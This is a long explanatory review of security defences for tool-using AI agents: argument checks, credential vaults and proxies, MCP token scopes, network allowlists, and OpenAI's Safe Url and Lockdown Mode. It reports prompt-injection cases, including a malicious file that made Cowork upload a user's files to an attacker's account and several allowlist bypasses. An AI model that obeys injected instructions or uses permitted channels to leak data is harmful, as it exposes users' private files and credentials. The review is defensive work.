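In the payment example, the list would permit one payment of $100 to the account in the named bill. Li and colleagues represent the permissions as tokens in a Petri net, a formal model in which a step can run only when the tokens it requires are present. Tool output can supply a value that a permission requires, but it can't create a token. The limit on uses also matters, because a second payment to a known biller has a recipient from the right source, so checking origins alone wouldn't stop it.

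Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks: AgentDojo; ASB, whose attacks include instructions planted in an agent's memory; MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions; and AgentLAB, which spreads an attack over many steps and records. They used four models, but AgentLAB's runs were too long for Gemma-3-27B, which left 15 pairings of model and benchmark. ToolFence had or tied for the lowest attack success rate in all 15. The table gives the results for Qwen3-max, including the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

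| Benchmark | Attack success: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence | Tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

ToolFence was also much faster than CaMeL. On 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, the average run took 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 seconds with ToolFence (1.63 times as long) and 81.7 seconds with CaMeL (12.95 times). CaMeL's model has to write a program and sometimes rewrite it after an error, whereas ToolFence doesn't need a language model to approve a call that its list already covers.

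The checks on arguments account for much of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. When they instead removed the ability to add permissions during a task, attack success barely changed, but the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. This suggests that the initial list of permissions often leaves out a step the task needs.

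No attack in these tests was adapted to ToolFence. The AgentDojo attacks followed six fixed templates, and an automated attacker had refined the AgentLAB attacks against a different model. The 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo should therefore be treated with the same caution as the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues overturned for other defences. On AgentLAB, even these fixed attacks succeeded in 20.1% to 38.3% of cases, depending on the model. Some planted false options that looked like legitimate next steps. Others exploited the fact that a language model sets some of the permissions, although code enforces them all exactly. These attacks spread their instructions over several records, so that a harmful action seemed necessary and the reviewing model granted too broad a permission.

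### Values that come from the right place but are wrong

A value from a trusted source may still not be the one the user meant. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". The agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The address passes an origin check because the directory is trusted, and the mistake happens without any injection. An outdated directory or an insider's document can cause the same mistake.

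Ameur and colleagues built 50 such cases, and checking only where the data came from let all 50 through. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares each sensitive argument with a record of what the user authorised, such as the manager's actual address. It blocked all 50 cases and completed 50 matching legitimate tasks. A simplified imitation of CaMeL's check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked all 50 cases. However, it refused 16 of the legitimate tasks because the user had referred to a person or server by a familiar name. IntentFlow's results depend on a manually written directory of such names and on correct records of the user's intent, which the researchers supplied.

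The user's own request can also contain the wrong value. In another test of ToolFence, five of 285 unauthorised calls got past every check. All five came from one bank task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account as the new landlord's, so the account had the origin that the rule required. The destination in Anthropic's February exercise would also have the required origin.

### Who assigns the labels

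These checks depend on identifying which arguments are sensitive and where each value originated, and both are hard to establish automatically. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* using PACT, a monitor that assigns each argument a role. PACT lets text from a web page fill an argument whose role is content, such as the body of an email, but not one whose role is target, such as the recipient. When the researchers supplied correct labels, PACT completed every task and stopped every attack in their diagnostic tests. When PACT inferred the labels for 20 real MCP tools, it got 87.1% of the roles and 77.4% of the origins right.

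If a monitor wrongly labels a value as untrusted, it blocks legitimate work. PACT assigns the less trusted label when the correct one is uncertain, so most of its errors should be wrongly blocked actions. On AgentDojo, it stopped every attack with the three strongest of five models, but agents using those models completed only 38.1% to 46.4% of their tasks. CaMeL's completion rates were 8 to 16 percentage points lower.

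The opposite error, missing a sensitive argument, lets attacks through. Ameur and colleagues had software infer the roles of 150 arguments from six outside connectors, and it missed 25.9% of the sensitive ones. IntentFlow would have skipped its strict check on each of these. IntentFlow's main results don't reflect such errors because the researchers declared the roles by hand.

The language model adds uncertainty too, because if it reads ten documents and then writes an address, nobody can say for certain which documents influenced the address. FIDES treats everything in the context as an influence, which is safe but quickly makes everything untrusted. Conflux applies the same principle to people, allowing an action only if every person whose information influenced it has permission to take it, much like the rule of thumb that David C passed on. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that this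 rule prevents anyone from gaining authority through the agent, but only if the system records every influence, including those on the choice of tool. They make no claim about how many tasks an agent could still complete.

### Instructions the user wants the agent to follow

Some legitimate tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. Li and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails the user a code, and the agent has to follow the site's directions to fetch the code and enter it on another page. In many of AgentDojo's bank tasks, the agent likewise has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES fails most of these by design, because reading the file makes the context untrusted and the policy then blocks the transfer.

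*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes filling in a task from expanding it. In its example, a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. A search result may supply the report's file name, because the user has already authorised sending that report, but it may not add a second recipient. SARA, the paper's system, applies this test before each consequential call and kept attack success at or below 0.63% in its four main settings on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. However, the test requires judging what the request covers, and SARA's judgements about meaning can be wrong. The distinction also doesn't help when a user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, a case the paper leaves out of scope.

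### False content in a permitted place

None of these systems checks whether the content it lets through is true. IntentFlow stopped all 134 attacks on sensitive arguments in its main test, but 24 of the 32 attacks on content succeeded, changing email subjects, event descriptions and file text, where the agent is supposed to use outside material. Jacob and colleagues point out that an agent that trades shares based on the mood of a social media site would sell if an attacker flooded the site with negative posts, even if the agent received the mood only as a number.

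As with Progent, a misleading answer can do harm even if the agent makes no forbidden call. In FIDES, an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, and the user may never learn what the other messages said. Tallam and Miller (2025) note in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final answer, so a summary can repeat a document's hidden request to forward a file, and the reader may do so. In 2023, Willison warned of a similar trick in which the answer persuades the user to paste private data into the attacker's website.

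## Does it help to keep credentials where the agent cannot read them?

An attacker who steals a key can use it without the limits placed on the agent, so some developers store credentials outside the agent's environment and have a separate program add them to the agent's requests. This makes credentials much harder to steal, but it doesn't by itself limit what the agent can do with the access they provide.

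### The first design of Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents, a service from 2026, runs customers' agents on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's engineers initially put every part of an agent into one container, an isolated environment for running programs. This container held the host, the session log, the code Claude generated and the credentials. An attacker could obtain the credentials just by using a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment.

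If the agent leaked one of those tokens, an attacker could use it to start new sessions without the limits the developer had set for that agent, and assign them tasks. Anthropic presents this as a weakness in the design and doesn't report that anyone exploited it.

The engineers moved the host out of the container, leaving the container as a sandbox for generated code. They had reasons besides security. Previously, if a container failed, the whole session was lost, and every session had to wait for a container to start even if it never ran any code. Policies that block tool calls usually reduce the number of tasks agents complete, but this separation made the product better to use, and the median wait for an agent's first output fell by about 60%.

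### Access without the secret

Code in the sandbox still has to reach private repositories and outside services. For repositories, Anthropic's service uses an access token during sandbox setup to copy the repository in and connect the copy to the original through Git. The agent can then fetch and submit changes without handling the token. The token's safety depends on where setup leaves it, because Git can store a token in a repository's configuration file, where any code in the sandbox could read it.

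For other tools, Anthropic keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. The agent reaches the outside service through a proxy that accepts only a token tied to the session. Suppose Alice asks an agent to post a summary of some bug reports to Slack, and the developer's application has already stored her Slack credential.

1. The application creates a session and attaches Alice's vault to it.
2. The model outputs a tool call with the name of the Slack tool, a channel and the text of the message.
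3. The host routes the call to the proxy, which receives the session's token with it.
4. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault and sends the request to Slack's MCP server with that credential attached.
5. The server checks the credential and posts the message. The result goes back to the model, and the credential stays behind.

| Part | What it has | What it lacks |
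|---|---|---|
| Model | Alice's request and everything else in the context | The Slack credential |
| Sandbox | Generated code and working files | The Slack credential |
| Host | The session log and the tool call | The Slack credential |
| Proxy | The call, the session token and the Slack credential | The conversation that led to the call |
| Slack's server | The request and Alice's credential | Any sign of whether Alice or an injection prompted it |

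The session token is also a credential, but a thief should gain less from it because the proxy uses it to look up the other credentials and never returns them.

Using a vault also makes it more important to protect the workspace's API keys. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* warns that vaults belong to a whole workspace, so anyone with an API key for that workspace can use the credentials in them. Leaving such a key in the sandbox would bring back much of the original problem, because the agent could read it.

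### Placeholders and their gaps

Many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable. The vault puts a placeholder in that variable, and a proxy replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. Code that prints the variable gets only the placeholder. OpenAI's vaults work in much the same way. The developer lists the hosts that the sandbox may contact and, separately, the hosts that may receive the key.

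The second list, which limits the hosts that can receive the real key, provides most of the protection. Anthropic lets developers leave it unrestricted for programs whose destinations they can't name in advance. The proxy will then supply the real key to any host the sandbox can reach, including one an attacker runs, so Anthropic strongly recommends a limited list.

Developers can also set which parts of a request may contain the key. Most services read it from a header, a labelled field sent before the main content. By default, Anthropic's proxy also replaces placeholders with the key in the body, which an agent often assembles from the material it is working on. Restricting replacement to headers prevents the key from being exposed through the body, without affecting most programs.

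The replacement works only on outgoing requests. When a program uses a stored key to obtain a temporary token, the service's reply delivers that token to the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to make that exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault. Programs that use the key in a calculation fail. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires a signature computed from the key, and one computed from the placeholder is invalid.

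Removing a credential has different effects in the two products. Anthropic's service periodically looks up credentials again, so running sessions pick up a replacement or deletion without a restart. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential neither stops a running session nor revokes the token with the company that issued it. A developer who suspects misuse has to stop the session and revoke the token separately.

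### The argument about narrow tokens

Anthropic could have kept the tokens in the container and reduced what they allowed. It calls this narrow scoping an obvious mitigation, but objects that it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that Claude keeps getting smarter. Its engineers had seen another assumption about Claude become outdated. They had programmed a host to reset the context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it neared its context limit, but the resets proved useless with Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't tend to finish early.

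The objection is only partly right. A service that correctly enforces a read-only token refuses every attempt to write, however capable the model is. But whoever issues the token still has to guess whether the operations it permits are harmless. A token for reading an issue tracker may look safe, but if somebody pastes a password into an issue, a more capable model is more likely to find it and work out where it can be used. Because Anthropic keeps the token out of the agent's reach, it no longer has to predict what a thief could do with it.

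Even if a proxy hides the token, an agent that can request every operation the token permits may still find the same password through authorised calls. Only a narrower permission would prevent this.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* argues for narrow tokens on practical grounds. If a token with broad permissions leaks, it exposes data unrelated to the task the token was issued for. Revoking it interrupts every workflow that uses it, and the logs show one general permission instead of the specific operation the user meant to allow. A narrow token also stays limited if the vault or proxy fails, because the outside service enforces its limits. The main drawback is that an agent has to stop and obtain any permission it lacks.

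Anthropic reports no attack tests of either design, so this comparison rests on reasoning about what each can prevent. The two appear to protect against different things, which gives developers good reason to use both.

### Agents on the user's own computer

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs generated code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user's credentials stay in the real computer's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords and keys, and never enter the virtual machine. The virtual machine instead receives a token for that session with reduced permissions. Anthropic points out that revoking this token leaves the user's own token intact.

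Claude Code is much less restrictive by default, because its sandbox for the shell commands that Claude runs is turned off. When turned on, the sandbox stops commands from writing outside the project's directories and a temporary directory, and from contacting unapproved network hosts. Commands can still read nearly the whole computer, and Anthropic warns that this includes credential files. The sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block, so users have to list their own.

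With these defaults, the sandbox relies on network limits to prevent theft and does little to stop the agent from reading credentials. That can be enough, even against an attack like the one in the February exercise, if no permitted host will accept stolen data. But if a user relies on the network limit alone and it fails, nothing else prevents the theft.

Claude Code's setting for blocking a credential file applies only to sandboxed shell commands, so other tools may still be able to read the file. Claude's built-in tool for reading files follows separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, the user has to run Claude Code itself inside a container or virtual machine.

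Claude Code can also mask a credential with a placeholder, as the vaults do. For Amazon's cloud service, its proxy can recompute a request's signature with the real key, which avoids the signing problem that makes placeholders fail elsewhere. Masking a file is less dependable. The user can supply a pattern to find the secret in the file, but if the pattern matches nothing, the default setting lets commands on Linux read the real file. Anthropic advises blocking the whole file when a pattern might miss the secret.

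A project's own settings can block more files, but they can't authorise the proxy to release a credential. This is sensible because an attacker may have written the project.

### Passing tokens on under MCP

MCP bases its rules for remote servers on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token with one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. The rules are optional, and they don't cover the keys on a developer's laptop, because local servers are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead.

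Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an agent's software to name the server it wants a token for, and requires every server to reject tokens that were not issued for it. A server often has to call another service, and must then use a separate token from that service's authorization system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server to forward the token it received.

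If servers forwarded tokens, an attacker who compromised one service could use the tokens sent to it to access other services that accept them. The second service might also log the requests under the wrong party, and the caller might bypass limits that the first server was meant to apply. Anthropic's proxy follows the rule against forwarding because it replaces the session token with a different credential. Binding a token to one server works only if the system that issues tokens supports it.

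### Scopes that accumulate

A server can specify which scopes an operation needs, and the agent's software should then request only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the software requests every scope the server advertises. A server that advertises all its scopes therefore tends to issue broad tokens, which the Model Context Protocol lists as a cause of unnecessary damage when a token leaks.

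When a later call needs more, the server refuses it and names the missing scopes. The software should then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones:

S′ = S ∪ N,

where S is the set of scopes requested so far and N is the set the refused call needs. The set never shrinks under this rule, which is the reverse of Progent's monotonic confinement. A long-running agent can collect permissions from a dozen small tasks and still have all of them when it reads a hostile page.

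Each new token has to come from the authorization system, which can ask the user first, so the growth isn't automatic. The protocol recommends short-lived tokens, which reduce the harm if one leaks. They help less against an injection, because the software may renew the token while the agent keeps working. The protocol's security guide also recommends granting related scopes together to spare users repeated requests, though this somewhat weakens least privilege.

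### From session identifiers to handles

MCP also used to have sessions, but these were connections to a server and often didn't match one run of an agent. A server could issue a session identifier and use it to recognise later requests. The protocol's older security rules prohibited servers from treating the identifier as proof of who was calling. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the protocol's own Python toolkit nevertheless routed requests by identifier alone, without checking that the caller was the user who opened the session. Another user with a valid login and a leaked identifier could therefore take over the session.

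Session length was also unpredictable, because ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call while many desktop programs kept one open until the user quit. Alexander used a language model to help survey 1,000 open-source servers and found that 90% never referred to the session identifier in their own code. The July 2026 revision removed both sessions and identifiers (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

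A server that has to remember something between calls now returns a handle, such as the number of a shopping basket, and the model includes it in later calls. The handle is then in the model's context, so it will appear in chat logs and in instructions to subordinate agents, and an injection could get the model to disclose it. The server must therefore check that the logged-in user is entitled to use the handle, rather than accept it from anyone who has it.

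A server without logins can't check who is using a handle, so the handle works for anyone who has it. It is therefore a credential, and it sits in the model's context, which vaults are designed to keep free of credentials. Alexander recommends giving handles at least 128 bits of randomness and a limited lifetime. The randomness prevents guessing, but if a handle leaks, only the expiry limits its use.

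### Using a credential without seeing it

Keeping a credential out of an injected agent's reach stops the agent from copying it, but the agent can still ask the proxy to use it. If a bug report in Alice's task contains an injection, the agent may post private material to the wrong Slack channel, and the proxy will attach her credential as it would for any other post. The proxy is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler.

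Hiding the credential still limits the attacker considerably, because every misuse has to pass through a program that can log or refuse it. Since July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web carry the tool's name in a header, so a proxy can filter by tool without reading the rest of the request. To catch a message to the wrong recipient, the proxy also has to check the arguments, using rules like those that Progent and ToolFence apply.

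Anthropic advises developers deploying agents to use a proxy that adds credentials outside the agent's boundary, and also to give the agent's account minimal permissions. It warns that an agent with permissive credentials for an allowed site might use that site to send data out. In OpenAI's example of a vault for GitHub, the developer permits only the tools for searching and reading issues, so the agent has no tool for changing anything there.

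Splitting work between agents doesn't automatically limit which credentials each one can use. In Managed Agents, a vault's credentials apply to every agent in a session, and any agent whose definition includes the matching server can use them. A developer who assigns one agent to read untrusted text therefore has to leave sensitive servers out of that agent's definition.

A vault is no help at all if the attacker supplies a different key, as in the incident with Cowork's network rules.

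### The agent's identity or the user's

When a proxy attaches Alice's credential, Slack treats the agent as Alice. Anthropic asks whether an agent should instead have its own identity, and suggests the eventual answer may be a blend of the two.

An agent that uses Alice's identity can't open anything she can't, which prevents the narrow kind of confused deputy attack. But the agent may have far more access than the task needs. The outside service also has trouble telling Alice's actions from the agent's, and revoking the agent's access may lock her out too.

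An agent with its own account can have fewer permissions than any of its users, and an administrator can suspend it without affecting them. But if several people share the agent, its account needs access to everything any of them might ask for. The narrow confused deputy problem then returns unless the system also checks who made each request.

One way to combine the user's and agent's identities would be to allow an operation only if both have permission for it. Cowork's session token partly does this, since it has fewer permissions than the user's and can be revoked separately. Checking both identities would not show whether an injection prompted the call, because the user and the agent may both have permission for a malicious action.

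Under MCP, software that acts for a user should request more scopes when a server refuses a call, while software that acts on its own behalf may give up. This distinction becomes awkward when an agent runs on a schedule, as Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes for nightly data syncs and weekly compliance scans, because the agent may use a person's credential when that person isn't there to approve anything.

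## How can data leave through a destination that the rules allow?

A network allowlist restricts the addresses an agent can send data to, but usually not the content of the data or the account that receives it. An attacker who can receive data at a permitted address therefore doesn't need to bypass the list.

### What a network allowlist checks

Claude Code's optional sandbox uses a typical allowlist of domains. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the operating system blocks sandboxed commands from using the network, except for one connection to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy connects a command to a website if the site's domain, such as github.com, is on the list, and otherwise asks the user. The restriction also covers every program a command starts, so the agent can't avoid it by writing a script.

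Leaving aside the question to the user, the rule for a request r with destination d(r) and a list L of permitted domains is

allow r ⇔ d(r) ∈ L.

A request often includes a credential that determines which account it acts on. The rule covers neither this credential nor the rest of the request's contents. Anthropic's proxy couldn't check them anyway, because programs normally encrypt their web traffic and the proxy doesn't decrypt it by default. The proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that code can sometimes exploit this to reach a host outside the list.

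Anthropic says that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may also let data out. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a rule that lets an agent upload code to its user's project may also allow uploads to a stranger's. A proxy that inspects requests can reduce this risk. The cloud version of Claude Code uses one for Git, which checks that the agent is submitting changes only to the configured branch and then adds the real credential.

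Even a plain allowlist is much more dependable than a warning to the model. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested both on an agent that used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send a secret from the agent's context to an outside address. The table shows the results of 30 runs with each defence.

| Defence | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
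|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Network allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The allowlist blocked every attempt, although it didn't make the model any harder to fool. The researchers made the attack easier by using a small model and putting the secret directly in its context, but the attack was also easy to block because the attacker's domain was plainly not on the list. Lan and colleagues point out that a real attacker might take over a permitted site, or use one that redirects visitors elsewhere.

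In a larger set of 480 runs without these defences, data got out in 88.1%. The agent's final answer looked harmless in 95% of those cases, so the user would rarely have noticed the theft. Inspecting the contents of outgoing requests can help, but a filter that examines each request separately may miss a secret sent in several pieces.

### Files that left through Anthropic's own address

In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a prompt injection could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker, as The Decoder reported. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine with a network allowlist. The list had to include Anthropic's API, which programs use to access Claude, because Cowork can't work without it.

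According to Anthropic, a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list. The sandbox and the separate storage of the user's credentials both worked as designed, but the attack didn't need those credentials.

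According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), PromptArmor also said that the same flaw had come to light in Claude Code in October 2025 and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function reachable through that domain. For example, permission to contact Anthropic's API included permission to upload files to any Anthropic account. Cowork's users trusted Anthropic with their files, but that didn't keep the files from ending up in another customer's account. A developer therefore has to consider what a stranger could do through each permitted domain, as well as whether its owner is honest.

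### Checking whose account a request uses

Anthropic's repair was a proxy that intercepts requests to its API and checks the credential in each one. If k(r) is that credential and s is the token issued to the current session, the added rule is

allow r to Anthropic's API ⇔ k(r) = s.

The proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though the key is valid. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another site, which would give the agent an indirect route to that site.

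The check had to sit inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, the upload looked the same as an ordinary customer storing files in their own account. Only the virtual machine had the information to show that the request came from a Cowork session belonging to someone other than the account's owner.

A drawback of running the check inside the virtual machine is that the agent also runs code there, and that code must not be able to alter the check. Of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, four operate from inside the virtual machine's operating system and two from outside. Those two would survive even if the agent took full control of the operating system.

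The repair covers only one domain, so if an administrator permits another service where anyone can open an account, that service needs its own check. Some traffic also bypasses the allowlist. Cowork's web search runs either on the model provider's servers or in the desktop application outside the sandbox, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the allowlist applies to neither. A search query can therefore carry private data to the search service without being checked against the allowlist.

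Other companies have made similar mistakes. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, collects several cases:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity restricted its browser to listed domains, but the default list included a public service that records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there. Removing the service from the list would close this route. Google described data theft through its browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix.
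- Salesforce's Agentforce loaded images only from listed domains, but the registration of one of them had expired, and researchers bought it. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on the links its agent can produce.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load images from outside sites, which passed data on to whoever ran them. Blocking those images would close this route.

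In the Microsoft case, the permitted recipient was the user, which was about the safest choice possible. The data still leaked when the user's mail program displayed the message.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

These attacks all require an agent that has access to private data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

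Willison's combination is narrower than Meta's Rule of Two, which also counts the ability to change things as a danger. An agent that can't communicate externally could still follow an injected instruction to delete the user's files.

People often create the combination without realising it, because MCP encourages them to mix tools from different suppliers and each tool may be reasonable on its own. The route by which data leaves is particularly easy to miss. Even if an agent has no tool for sending messages, data can reach an outside site when the agent loads an image from it or the user clicks a link the agent provides.

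Developers usually remove the outward channel. An email assistant needs private mail, which inevitably includes text from strangers, but it can often do its job without contacting arbitrary websites. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this kind of leak between 2023 and 2025, and reports that the suppliers usually fixed it by closing the outward channel. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's Safe Url checks addresses before the agent contacts them, and its Lockdown Mode stops the agent from contacting most addresses.

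### Safe Url: has anyone published this address?

A web address can carry private data to the site it points to. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company didn't rely on a list of reputable sites. Many such sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first domain may miss the real destination. A strict list also produces frequent warnings about harmless pages, and people learn to click through the warnings.

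Safe Url checks the exact address instead. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web pages in an index, much as a search engine does, without any access to users' conversations or accounts. When the agent is about to load an address u, the system compares it with the set P of addresses in the index:

load u automatically ⇔ u ∈ P.

An address that was already published is unlikely to contain a secret from the current conversation. If the address isn't in the index, the system either tells the agent to try something else or shows the user a warning and asks for confirmation. OpenAI applies the check to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in deep research, a feature that reads many sources to write a report.

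For the inbox agent, this would allow a link to a published article on any site, not just the six on its list. But a newsletter may give each subscriber a different link to track who clicks. Those links would probably not be in the index, so the user would have to approve them or find the article another way.

OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. Even that protection is incomplete, because the agent's choice between public pages can reveal information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, written by a researcher who reported the original problem in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but warns that small amounts of information can still get out. It suggests temporarily saving a page's contents or preventing repeat visits to an address within a session, either of which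 would reduce what a site's owner could learn.

The same researcher found that OpenAI's earlier version of the check was missing from its Mac and iPhone apps. A company with many products has to apply such a check everywhere its software can load an address.

Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude has a similar rule, based on where the agent got the address. Claude may fetch an address that the user typed or that its search tool returned. It could once also follow links on pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's page could supply more permitted addresses. According to Willison, the researcher Ayush Paul used this flaw to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed it by no longer letting the tool follow those links.

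### Lockdown Mode: closing the way out

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June. Ordinary code disables features that could send data out, whatever the model has read. Where OpenAI can't give a strong guarantee that a feature won't send data out, it switches the feature off completely. The table shows the current restrictions, as listed in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

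| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Saved copies of pages only, which may be old or missing |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user can't give it network access |
| Downloading files for data analysis | Off |
| Apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the setting's protections |
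| Apps in workspaces with an administrator | The administrator decides |

Users can still upload files and generate images. The setting doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, users' ability to share conversations, or network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

When an agent browses with Safe Url, it still contacts the site, so the site's owner can see which page it chose. In Lockdown Mode, the agent reads a saved copy instead and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the owner learns nothing from the visit, however the model chose the page.

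A saved page or an uploaded file may still contain an injection that leads ChatGPT to give a wrong answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, because risk may remain from connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques.

Apps matter most in workspaces with an administrator, where Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. It regards reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, although reading can still give the agent sensitive data. Writing is acceptable only if the administrator is confident that only trusted people will see the result. For example, if an app can add text to a document that outsiders can open, an injection could make the agent publish private data there. Cowork's allowlist has the same problem with permitted domains.

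Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approves of Lockdown Mode because it directly restricts the channel through which data could leave and doesn't rely on an AI system that an attacker might fool. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. The inference is reasonable, since OpenAI would have little reason to disable live browsing in Lockdown Mode if its other safeguards could guarantee the same result. This doesn't mean that theft is common, and OpenAI says that most users don't need the setting.

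A mistake in the code can also leave a channel open. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT had an unforeseen outward channel, which OpenAI closed in February, and that there was no evidence of misuse. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw in a preview feature that let researchers bypass Lockdown Mode. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

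### What closing the channel costs

The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* observes that Lockdown Mode removes much of the value of ChatGPT's research and agent tools. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, acknowledges the tradeoff but considers it worthwhile for people at higher risk because of who they are or what data they handle.

How much a user loses to the restrictions depends on the task. A lawyer who uploads contracts and asks for a comparison may hardly notice them. The inbox agent could summarise messages but might not find this morning's articles among the saved pages. An agent that books travel couldn't work at all, because booking requires sending the traveller's details to another company.

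Users on personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes the mode more convenient, but users have to judge which chats are safe, and they may be most tempted to turn it off when a task needs both private data and the live web. Lockdown Mode doesn't cover Codex, which has its own internet access setting that lets developers permit particular domains and types of request. OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk".

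The alternative is to leave the channel open and rely on a model to catch misuse. Anthropic argued for this approach in August 2026 for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to approve the agent's actions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and Gray Swan's results with its improved attacker show how quickly a low success rate can rise.

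Willison prefers to limit what coding agents can reach. For example, a developer can give an agent credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits and keep real customer data elsewhere. The agent can then use the live web, and an attacker whose injection succeeds can steal much less.

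## Which errors in the surrounding software have undone the limits?

The limits on an agent are enforced by ordinary programs, which have bugs. In several published cases, a limit failed because a program read a file too early, checked the wrong path or treated text as safe based on where it was stored. Sometimes the model played no part in the failure. Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code and Claude Cowork because Anthropic has described its own failures in some detail.

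### Settings read before the user agreed

When a developer first opens a folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether to trust it. The folder may hold a stranger's project, and the project's settings can define hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook from them before asking about trust.

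Asking whether the user trusts a folder protects them only if nothing in the folder can take effect before they answer. Anthropic fixed all three cases by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it parses or runs a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to be as wary of opening a project and loading its configuration as they are of a request from the internet.

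Anthropic doesn't identify the three reports, but the security firm Check Point disclosed three flaws from the same period. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes their causes and repairs.

| Reported | Cause | Anthropic's repair |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hooks ran after a general trust question that didn't mention them | A clearer warning, in August |
| September 2025 | A project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, which then started before the user answered | No tool server starts before the user approves, from September |
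| October 2025 | Claude Code sent requests containing the user's API key before the user answered, and the project could choose their destination | No requests before the user agrees, from December |

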